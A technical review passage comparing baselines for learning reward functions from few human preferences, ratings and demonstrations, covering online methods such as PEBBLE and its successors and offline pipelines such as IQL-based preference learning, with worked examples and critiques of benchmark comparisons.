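# Baselines for learning rewards from few preferences and demonstrations

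## What is being compared, and when is feedback scarce?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers what a person wants from that person's judgements or examples, then learns to behave accordingly. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. Someone has to specify that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. So they showed people pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function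 to the answers.

Collecting human answers takes time and money, and many researchers are now trying to reach the same behaviour with fewer of them. A claim to need fewer answers is always a comparison with something else. It can mislead if the method used for comparison was weak, if the task hardly needed a learned reward, or if the researchers counted feedback in a unit that made their method look better.

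### The learning problem

The usual description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define in full. An agent, meaning the program that acts, observes the current state, for example the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot. It picks an action, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward $r(s,a)$, one number per step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

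$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

In reward learning, the agent never receives $r$. It learns instead from a reward model, usually a neural network, trained on data from a teacher. Researchers mostly test new methods on tasks that have a built-in reward, called the true reward. They hide it from the agent, often have a program use it to give feedback in place of a person, and use it at the end to score the result.

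Feedback comes in two main forms, preference labels and demonstrations. A preference label records which of two segments a teacher judges better. A segment is a short stretch of consecutive states and actions cut from a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses segments of 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for robot arms. The teacher may also call the two segments equally good, or reject the pair as incomparable, which removes it from the data. A demonstration is a recording of a person or a trained policy doing the task, usually well.

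### From a label to a reward

To learn from labels, a reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted preferences. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Add up the predicted rewards over segment A to get $R_A$, and do the same for segment B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

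$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two returns enters the formula, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a game. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels the teacher actually gave become likely. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$L = -\,y \ln P(A \succ B) - (1-y)\ln P(B \succ A)$$

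with $y=1$ if the teacher chose A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie.

If the predicted returns are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the difference of 1.0 gives A a probability of 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313, if the teacher chose A, and −ln 0.269, or 1.313, if the teacher chose B, which is about four times as large. A tie gives the mean of the two, 0.813. The correction to the predicted difference is proportional to $y-P$, so choosing A increases the difference in proportion to 0.269, while choosing B reduces it in proportion to 0.731. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person responds at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.731 to 0.708. Once the reward model fits the labels, it scores every step the agent takes, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores.

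Because each return is a plain sum, the correction applies equally to the predicted reward of every step in a segment. If a robot walked well for 40 steps and stumbled for 10, the label doesn't show which steps were bad. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem for whole trajectories, where a comparison yields one bit and no direct information about single steps. Separating the good steps from the bad takes many overlapping comparisons.

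Preference labels also do not determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length, so the predicted preference stays the same. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *UBP2* that a whole class of reward functions would produce the same labels, and the learner ends up with one of them.

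Demonstrations raise a similar difficulty in a worse form. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which recorded behaviour is optimal or nearly so. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) presents preference learning as a search for the same hidden reward from different evidence. Many rewards can fit the same recordings. Suppose three recordings show a robot arm moving straight to a red cup at the left edge of a table. Rewards for reaching the cup, reaching anything red, or reaching the left edge would all fit. So would a reward of zero everywhere, since every behaviour is then optimal. More recordings with the cup in the same place would not help. Recordings with the cup elsewhere would rule out some candidates, but a small set seldom has enough of that variety. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the approach needs good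 demonstrations, that it struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Behavioural cloning is a simpler use of the same recordings that trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without learning a reward.

### How little is little?

A feedback budget is the total amount of feedback a method may use. Published budgets for preference labels span about three orders of magnitude. At the low end, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) used 15 comparisons to come close to the performance of the true reward in a small maze.

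| Work | Tasks | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Small two-dimensional maze | 15 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robotics, mostly locomotion | 700 (from people) |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari video games | 5,500 (from people) |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated walking robots | 500 to 2,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | 10,000 to 20,000 |
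| Nabail and colleagues | Simulated robot arm, ten tasks | 500 to 10,000 |

Demonstration budgets are smaller numbers, from a single recording to some tens, though one recording can hold hundreds of states and actions.

How much feedback a method appears to need can depend on whether it is measured in labels or in hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier researchers, who had asked people to compare whole trajectories. But the human time grew less than tenfold, because people compared clips of only a second or two and took three to five seconds on average to answer. About 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. The labels would cost more if a specialist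 had to provide them.

Whether a number of labels is small depends on the task. The clearest evidence comes from a single method, which Nabail and colleagues tested on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 97.8% for closing a door with 500 labels and 29.9% for the hammer task with 10,000. Relative to what the task needed, the door's budget was the more generous one, though some of the gap may come from the difficulty of learning to hammer with any reward.

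The size of the state also matters. Shin and colleagues started with five comparisons in their mazes, where the state consists of four numbers, and with 50 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose state consists of 17 numbers. They found that the larger state required more data for an accurate reward.

Whether feedback is scarce also depends on the reward model. The networks that Lee and colleagues used have three layers of 256 units, or more than 100,000 adjustable weights, and 500 binary labels supply at most 500 bits of information for setting them. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, note that reward models overfit and generalise poorly under such conditions. In two tasks with a simulated walker, the learned rewards clustered towards the middle of the range, and policies that relied on them earned much lower returns than policies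 with the true reward. To address this, they first learned a general description of the environment from unlabelled recordings, so that the labels only had to determine a vector of a few hundred numbers, with some fine-tuning. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success with only a handful of labels, using a pre-trained video model to infer the missing ones. Fifty labels could be far too few for a network that starts from random weights but enough for a method of this kind, so a label budget is hard to interpret without knowing what the learner had before it received any labels.

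### Four reference points

Once the budget is fixed, a score still has to be compared with another run. The literature uses four kinds of reference run, each for a different question.

The true-reward reference shows how much performance an agent loses by learning the reward instead of knowing it. Researchers run the same policy-learning algorithm on the true reward and compare the scores. For walking robots, Lee and colleagues' main measure is the return of the preference-based agent divided by the return of the agent with the true reward, so 1.0 means no loss. With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the performance of agents trained on the true reward on their simulated robotics tasks.

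In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The paper's tentative explanation is that the learned reward also gave credit to the behaviour that usually leads up to a success, which makes the task easier to learn. Performance with the true reward is therefore an approximate upper limit, and a method can exceed it without any error in the experiment.

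Training on an uninformative reward (zero, a constant or random noise) guards against the opposite mistake, crediting the reward model with a success that did not need one. On one set of recordings from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Shin and colleagues' agent scored 1,046 with the true reward and 1,127 with a constant, so a good score on those recordings is not evidence of a good reward model. A similar problem can arise when the agent learns by acting. Many simulated tasks end the run when the robot falls over, so even a constant positive reward favours staying upright. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks because they reveal part of the goal.

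Comparisons with earlier published methods matter to practitioners, who want to know whether a new method beats what is already available. Nabail and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.1% over the ten Meta-World tasks, against 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, two methods from 2022. The lead of about 15 points is substantial, but this comparison can't identify its cause, because the new method differs from both rivals in several respects: it learns a model of the environment and plans with it, gives a bonus to uncertain outcomes, and has its own way of choosing which pairs to show the teacher.

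To find the cause, researchers remove parts of the new method and run it again, which is called ablation. When Nabail and colleagues removed both the bonuses and the new choice of pairs, leaving only the planning, the average fell to 62.6%, about the same as the older methods. Removing only the new choice of pairs gave an average of 69.3%, and removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward gave 75.5%. The second result is half a point below the full method, which is no evidence that this bonus helps, since these tests used only five seeds (independent training runs) per task. A part can also make results worse. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

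Comparisons with older methods and ablations cannot explain the 29.9% result on the hammer task. Nabail and colleagues include no run on the true reward in their main results. If the same planner also failed at hammering with the true reward, more labels would not help. If it succeeded, either 10,000 labels were too few or the method used them badly.

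## Which baselines are used when preferences are collected during training?

When a person labels behaviour while the agent is still learning, each batch of labels changes the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the clips the person is asked about next. This loop can waste labels in ways that a fixed set of recordings cannot. Early on, the person may have to choose between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. Later, the clips may show something the agent stopped doing long ago. The usual baselines all use this basic loop and differ mainly in which kind of waste they are designed to remove.

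### The 2017 loop and PrefPPO

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the agent acts, the teacher compares segments of its recent behavior, the program refits the reward model to all the labels so far, and the policy trains on the new rewards before the cycle repeats.

The reward model keeps changing during training, so rewards stored with old experience can become outdated. Suppose the first reward model gives a simulated walker 0.8 per step for lunging forward, and later labels bring this down to 0.1 because the lunge ends in a fall. An agent that kept the old experience with the 0.8 reward would go on learning to lunge. Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done and then discard it. Because the agent must keep collecting new experience, it has to act for a very long time.

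Lee and colleagues re-implemented the 2017 method as PrefPPO for B-Pref. PrefPPO replaces the original algorithms with a newer on-policy one, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Its reward model is an ensemble of three networks trained separately on the same labels. In B-Pref's runs, PrefPPO also starts with 32,000 steps of label-free exploration, which the 2017 method did not have. A reader who sees "PrefPPO" in a results table therefore needs to check whether that phase was included.

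### PEBBLE, step by step

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, who also wrote B-Pref with a fourth author, published PEBBLE in 2021. PEBBLE keeps the reward model and Bradley-Terry loss of the 2017 method but changes other parts of the training procedure.

PEBBLE begins before the teacher has answered anything. An untrained policy moves at random, so its clips all look much alike, and a label on two of them tells the reward model very little. PEBBLE first trains the agent to visit as many different states as possible, using a reward that it computes from the agent's own experience:

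$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among the states in a sample of past experience. A state whose neighbour lies 2.0 away earns 0.69, and one whose neighbour lies 0.1 away earns −2.30, so the agent tends to move towards states it has seldom visited. The reward approximates the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they spread. In B-Pref this phase lasts 10,000 steps and needs no labels, so none are used on early comparisons that would be nearly worthless. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed the same problem in 2018 by starting from demonstrations, but those also take human time.

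PEBBLE then learns the policy with SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm. SAC stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so each environment step can be used in many updates. This directly reduces the number of environment steps needed. It also makes labels more useful indirectly, because the policy should improve further between feedback sessions, and the next questions are then about better behaviour.

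An off-policy algorithm brings back the problem of the lunging walker, because its buffer holds rewards from earlier versions of the reward model. To fix this, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of all stored experience every time the reward model changes. After the update, every old lunge has a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.8. A new label therefore corrects what the agent learns from all its past experience, and the correction can take effect before the agent repeats the mistake.

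In B-Pref's settings, PEBBLE has a budget of 500 labels on the simulated walker and collects 50 every 20,000 steps, so the budget runs out after ten sessions, or roughly 200,000 steps. Any later training uses a fixed reward model. With 10,000 labels on a robot arm, PEBBLE collects 50 every 5,000 steps, so collection continues for about a million steps.

### What B-Pref's head-to-head measured

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They gave both methods the label-free exploration phase, chose questions for both by disagreement between the reward models, and tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each task. PEBBLE did better in most cases, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. They compared performance after convergence, so PrefPPO's slower learning does not explain the difference.

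Both methods used the same exploration and query selection, so the comparison is between SAC with relabelling and PPO. It therefore doesn't show how much PEBBLE gains over the 2017 method as a whole, or how much exploring first helps. Testing both PEBBLE and PrefPPO without the exploration phase, at the same label budget, would have been useful. The people who ran the comparison had also invented one of the two methods, which is a minor concern, although the separate tuning reduces it.

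Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly when the simulated teacher made mistakes. Surprisingly, on the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, a teacher that called near-ties equal or refused to compare poor segments was more useful than one that always named the better segment. A likely reason is that a forced choice discards the size of the difference. An always-correct teacher gives the same label whether two segments differ by 0.01 or by 10 in true reward, and the loss pushes the predicted returns apart just as hard in both cases.

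### The successors

Six later methods turn up regularly as baselines, and all of them build on PEBBLE.

SURF, by Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), tries to get more training data out of each label. When the reward model is very confident about an unlabelled pair, SURF uses the model's prediction as the label (a pseudo-label). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a confidence of 0.99 requires the predicted returns to differ by at least 4.6, so with a threshold at that level only clear cases qualify. SURF also cuts shorter pieces out of labelled segments and keeps the original label, which turns one label into many training examples. Both methods can produce wrong labels. Training on pseudo-labels reinforces the model's confident mistakes, and if a robot walks well for 45 steps and trips in the last five, a crop that leaves out the trip carries the wrong label.

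SDP (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) trains the reward model on recordings of poor behaviour before the teacher gives any preferences. Such recordings are easy to get, since a random policy will produce them. SDP labels every step in them with the lowest reward the task allows, so the teacher doesn't have to use preference labels to show that this behaviour is bad. These pseudo-labels are crude, because even a poor run contains some sensible steps. SDP also starts with a set of recordings and the knowledge that they are poor, both of which plain PEBBLE lacks. Testing whether the pseudo-labels themselves help would require giving PEBBLE the same recordings, for instance in its replay buffer.

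REED (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) also uses unlabelled experience, to train part of its network to predict what follows from a given state and action. The reward model builds on the features learned this way, which are similar for states that lead to similar futures. A label on one stumble can then lower the predicted reward of other stumbles that look different in raw joint angles, so fewer labels are needed.

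RUNE (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the agent exploring after the opening phase. The agent receives the average prediction of the reward models plus a bonus for the spread between them. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one state and 0.5 each for another, the averages are equal, but only the first state earns a bonus, which is proportional to 0.24. The agent therefore visits states where the reward is uncertain, and the teacher then sees those states. A similar bonus barely improved the planner of Nabail and colleagues, which already had other exploration bonuses.

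QPA (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from recent behaviour, because a question can be informative about the reward in general but useless to the current policy. Suppose the buffer holds 200 episodes and only the last ten resemble what the agent does now. If the program drew both segments of a pair at random, the chance that both came from those ten would be 0.25%, and nearly every label would improve the reward in regions the agent no longer visits. Using recent behaviour should help most when the policy changes quickly, but it could hurt when the agent is stuck, because all the questions would then concern the behaviour it is stuck in.

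Meta-Reward-Net (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) adds a second level to the reward model's training. PEBBLE fits the rewards to the labels and relies on this to produce a good policy. Meta-Reward-Net first uses the current reward model to update the Q-function, the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. It then checks how well the Q-function fits the labels, and adjusts the reward model so that the next Q-function will fit them better. The labels are thus used to improve the Q-function, from which the policy chooses its actions. This takes more computation, because the program has to calculate how a change in the rewards would affect the Q-function.

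Comparisons under common conditions only modestly support these mechanisms. In Nabail and colleagues' tests, the average scores of RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net over ten robot-arm tasks differed by less than one percentage point, although the two methods share almost nothing beyond their PEBBLE base. RUNE reached 35.9% on opening a drawer and 4.6% on hammering, while Meta-Reward-Net reached 38.1% and 7.5%. The tests didn't include PEBBLE itself, so we can't tell from them whether either addition helped.

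### Why random questions are a necessary baseline

The most obvious way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose questions carefully. Methods that do this usually also introduce a new reward model or policy learner, so it's easy to overestimate how much the choice of questions helps. Isolating that effect requires also running the same learner with randomly drawn pairs.

Lee and colleagues ran this test with PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Disagreement selection takes the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Entropy selection takes the pairs on which a single predictor comes closest to 50:50. Coverage selection takes pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, regardless of the predictions. Disagreement and entropy selection both beat random choice, but coverage selection did not, and it slowed the program down.

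When the teacher could answer "equal", the two successful rules drew that answer more often than the other rules did, yet the agent still earned higher returns with them. The number of decisive answers is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels is. But this evidence comes from one task, and Christiano and colleagues' results with disagreement were mixed.

B-Pref also compared a constant number of questions per session with two other schedules, one that started with twice as many and tapered off, and one that started with half as many and grew. Neither improved much on the constant schedule in most tasks. There is therefore little reason to expect a new method to do better just because it asks most of its questions early.

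The selection rule that has fared best against random choice is one called InfoGain, and a small example shows why it differs from the others. Entropy here measures, in bits, how unpredictable an answer is: a 50:50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain one 0. InfoGain takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\right]$$

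$Q$ is the pair of segments being compared, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta$ is the weights of one plausible reward model. Suppose two reward models both give segment A a 50% chance of winning. The averaged prediction is 50:50, and InfoGain is zero because the answer would not help decide between the models. If one model predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50:50, but InfoGain is 0.71 bits because the answer would indicate which model to trust. Entropy selection based on the averaged prediction scores these two pairs the same. Disagreement distinguishes them, but it rates predictions of 30% and 70% the same as 60% and 100%, while InfoGain is about twice as high for the latter (0.24 bits against 0.12).

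Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested such rules with five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, trains only one network, on a small labelled warm-up set. It records the 200 main directions in which the network's weights moved during this training, then treats the reward model as a point in that 200-dimensional space. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, estimates the point and its uncertainty and updates both after each label. The program can then sample many plausible reward models with little computation. The other four methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network to vary its predictions), and two approximate Bayesian methods, the Laplace approximation and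 sampling of the last layer's weights.

Each of the five methods ran once with random questions and once with chosen ones, on 12 tasks with 60 labels. InfoGain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random selection for at least one. Even with random questions, PreferenceEKF predicted unseen labels at least as well as the other methods, so part of its lead does not come from active learning. PreferenceEKF drew 100 reward models while the ensemble had five, but it was still ahead when Zhou and Biyik used five for every method.

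Two features limit what this result shows about learning during training. First, the segments came from existing recordings, so a well-chosen question could not lead the agent to new behaviour that would allow better questions. Second, the better predictions did not produce better policies. Policies trained on the active methods' learned rewards all performed similarly, matching a policy trained on the true reward or falling slightly below it. This may be because 60 labels were enough for every method, or because the recordings hardly needed an accurate reward, as with the Hopper data on which Shin and colleagues got a good score with a constant reward. The standard algorithm also uses a labelled warm-up set that is not counted in the question budget, though Zhou and Biyik report that it remains effective without one.

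### What the newest papers compare with

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4 and compares it with one of the broader recent sets of baselines. Instead of comparing clips, the teacher watches one at a time and places it in an ordered class such as bad, neutral or good. R4 draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and class. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The ranking uses a smoothed form of sorting so that the reward model can learn from the error. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), fixes numerical boundaries between the classes and pulls every clip towards the middle of its class. R4 only requires clips from a higher class to rank above clips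 from a lower one.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies. They ran each method five times. The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
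| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4's average is 595, and the preference-based methods range from 203 to 245. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the algorithm. The budget counted one rating as equal to one comparison, which favours the preference methods in viewing time because their teacher sees two clips per label. But a rating can carry more information. The simulated teacher for the walking task began with 16 classes, which allow up to 4 bits per rating, while a choice between two clips conveys at most 1. The teacher also assigned the classes from the true return, without error.

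RbRL serves as a control because it also learns from ratings. On the two quadruped tasks it does about as well as R4, and both are far ahead of every preference method. This suggests that R4's advantage there comes more from the ratings, or something else the two methods share, than from its loss function. On the other four tasks RbRL does much worse than R4 and often worse than PEBBLE, so ratings alone are not enough. Among the preference methods, QPA comes closest to R4, on the walking task, where their means differ by 109 points with spreads of 173 and 199. If those spreads are between runs, five runs per method are too few to establish a difference. Kharyal and colleagues report the difference in final return as significant, but their test found no difference in performance over the whole of training.

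Kharyal and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of the trajectories met during training matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the running cheetah, PEBBLE scored 0.88 and R4 only 0.60, yet R4's policy achieved a return of 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. Each method was judged on trajectories from its own training, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, PEBBLE's weak return on that task evidently did not come from failing to rank its own trajectories.

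The evidence that R4 outperforms RbRL is cleaner. In each of three tasks with fixed recordings, where only the loss differed, R4 learned faster or finished with a higher score. Kharyal and colleagues then had eight people rate clips of a reaching arm and of Hopper, and trained both methods on 100 ratings per person. On Hopper, R4's policies averaged 1,410 and RbRL's 724. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, so R4 does not depend on the consistent ratings of a simulated teacher. But nobody in that study gave preference labels, so it can't show whether an hour of rating is more useful than an hour of comparing.

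Nabail and colleagues tested their planning method, UBP2, against RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and a version of UBP2 that only plans. At each step UBP2 uses its learned model of the environment to imagine 512 short action sequences and refines them over six rounds, looking for the highest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^{r}_t+\lambda_d\sigma^{d}_t\right)+\gamma^{H}\left(\hat q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^{q}_H\right)$$

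The terms $\hat r$ and $\hat q$ are the predicted reward and the predicted value after the planning horizon $H$, which is 7 or 11 steps. Each $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics or the value, and the weights $\lambda$ are adjusted automatically during training. The agent carries out only the first action and then plans again. When the labels run out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

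UBP2 scores each pair of segments by averaging the ensemble's predicted probabilities that the first segment wins and adding the spread of those predictions. It then asks about the pairs with the highest scores. Oddly, this rule can prefer a question whose answer the reward models already agree on, which is the opposite of what InfoGain would do. For example, a pair scores 0.99 if every model gives the first segment a 99% chance of winning, but 0.95 if one of two models gives it 95% and the other 5%. Nabail and colleagues nonetheless found that UBP2's rule beat disagreement and entropy selection on difficult robot-arm tasks, where entropy selection's success rate fell to 0.1% in one case. This is possibly because the rule favours pairs containing a clearly successful segment, and those segments may be the ones worth confirming when success is rare.

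The size of UBP2's lead depends on the task. On opening a drawer, its success rate averaged over the whole of training was 77.7%, about twice that of either rival. On sweeping an object into a hole it averaged 36.4% to RUNE's 35.5%, and on pressing a coffee-machine button RUNE was ahead, with 90.4% to 86.2%. In a test with camera images instead of joint positions, a method without a learned environment model did better than UBP2 on the running cheetah. Averaging success over training gives a higher score to a method that reaches the same final success with the same labels in fewer steps. Planning with a learned model is well known to reduce the number of steps needed, so part of UBP2's lead may come from using less robot time, not fewer labels.

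### Is PEBBLE still a demanding reference?

PEBBLE is no longer hard to beat. In the comparison by Kharyal and colleagues, it has the lowest average of the five methods, and R4 beats it on every task. These results probably understate what PEBBLE can do, though, because they ran the baselines in their default configurations, whereas B-Pref tuned PEBBLE's settings for each task. They also tried the baselines with their own question schedule, which has more frequent questions early on, but the baselines performed the same or worse. They report 10 or 20 labels per session but no total, so it's unclear how far their budget was below the 500 to 2,000 labels that B-Pref allowed on similar tasks. A new method can look strong against PEBBLE just because PEBBLE has too few labels or is badly tuned.

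Replacing PEBBLE with a newer method doesn't solve this. SURF and QPA have better averages than PEBBLE in the same comparison, but PEBBLE is ahead of both on the running quadruped, and QPA's advantage comes entirely from the walker and the cheetah. With five runs and large spreads, some of these reversals may be noise. Still, they mean that beating RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, as UBP2 does, doesn't show that a method would also beat PEBBLE. PEBBLE is also the version without the add-ons, so a comparison that omits it can't show what any add-on contributed. Researchers still need to include PEBBLE, but a lead over it alone is weak evidence that a method needs fewer labels than the best available alternative.

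## Which baselines are used when the trajectories are fixed in advance?

Some teams have thousands of recordings of a robot at work but can't run a half-trained policy on the hardware. In this offline setting, the agent learns only from the recordings, so it can't test during training whether an action with a high learned reward is actually good.

### The plain baseline: a reward model and IQL

Shin and colleagues call the offline pipeline OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning). A teacher compares a few pairs of recorded segments, and a reward model is fitted to the answers in the usual way. The reward model then scores every recorded step, including the great majority that no teacher has seen. In the small maze where 15 comparisons were enough, those comparisons determined the rewards of a million steps. Finally, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the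 scored recordings.

The recordings don't have to show the behaviour that the teacher wants. Shin and colleagues recorded random actions in CartPole, a simulation of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was balanced and in view for 23 of 200 steps on average in those recordings. It was balanced for 111 steps under the policy that OPRL trained from them.

The standard baseline is the simplest version of this pipeline. Its reward model is Markovian, so it predicts reward from only the current state and action. It trains its policy with IQL (implicit Q-learning; Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). Results tables often list this combination as P-IQL or MR.

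IQL deals with a problem specific to offline learning. A Q-function can overrate an action that nobody recorded. An online agent would try the action and find out, but an offline agent keeps the error and passes it on to its estimates for earlier states. IQL therefore evaluates only recorded actions. It learns $Q(s,a)$ from the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it learns that value, $V(s)$, by minimising

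$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert \kappa - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s)) \rvert\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right]$$

With $\kappa$ above 0.5, the loss penalises $V$ more for being below a good action's value than for being above a bad action's value by the same amount. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, but $\kappa=0.7$ gives $V=0.7$, closer to the value of the better action. The policy then copies the recorded actions with weights $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. At $\beta=3$ the two weights are 2.46 and 0.12, so the better action counts about 20 times as much.

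If the reward is zero everywhere, $Q$ and $V$ are also zero and every recorded action has a weight of 1, so IQL does the same as behavioural cloning. Cloning is therefore a useful second baseline, because a learned reward that leads to a worse policy than cloning is worse than a zero reward.

### What the alternatives change

Preference Transformer (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward depend on history. For example, whether a robot should wipe a table again depends on whether it has already wiped it, which its current joint angles don't show. A transformer reads the segment up to each step and outputs a reward and a weight for that step. The weighted sum replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a few decisive steps can account for a label. IQL then trains on these rewards as before. This flexibility could be a drawback with very few labels, since more reward functions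 will fit them.

LiRE (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) keeps a Markovian reward model but collects the labels differently. It builds a ranked list of segments and inserts each new one by binary search. The teacher compares the new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ranking 100 segments this way takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 ordered pairs for training. There is almost no saving with only ten answers, which can rank about six segments and yield 15 pairs, whereas ten separate comparisons would cover up to 20 different segments. LiRE needs a teacher who can answer follow-up questions, so it is a poor fit for a stored set of labels.

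Three of the common baselines have no separate reward model. IPL (inverse preference learning; Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) relies on the fact that a Q-function already implies a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

If $Q$ is 5.0, the average value of the next state $s'$ is 4.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is $5.0 - 0.99 \times 4.5 = 0.545$. IPL puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the Q-function directly on the preference labels, so there is one fewer network to fit and tune.

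CPL (contrastive preference learning; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) also changes the assumption about how people judge. Suppose one segment shows a robot arm that starts far from a cup and moves straight towards it, while another shows an arm dawdling right beside the cup. If the reward is closeness to the cup, the dawdling arm has the higher total, yet a person might well prefer the other one. CPL assumes that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less far short of the best available. The measure of an action is its advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, under the best policy. CPL works in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, where this advantage equals $\alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$, a constant times the log-probability that the best policy gives to the action. The predicted preference then depends on the policy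 alone:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_A-G_B)}}, \qquad G = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

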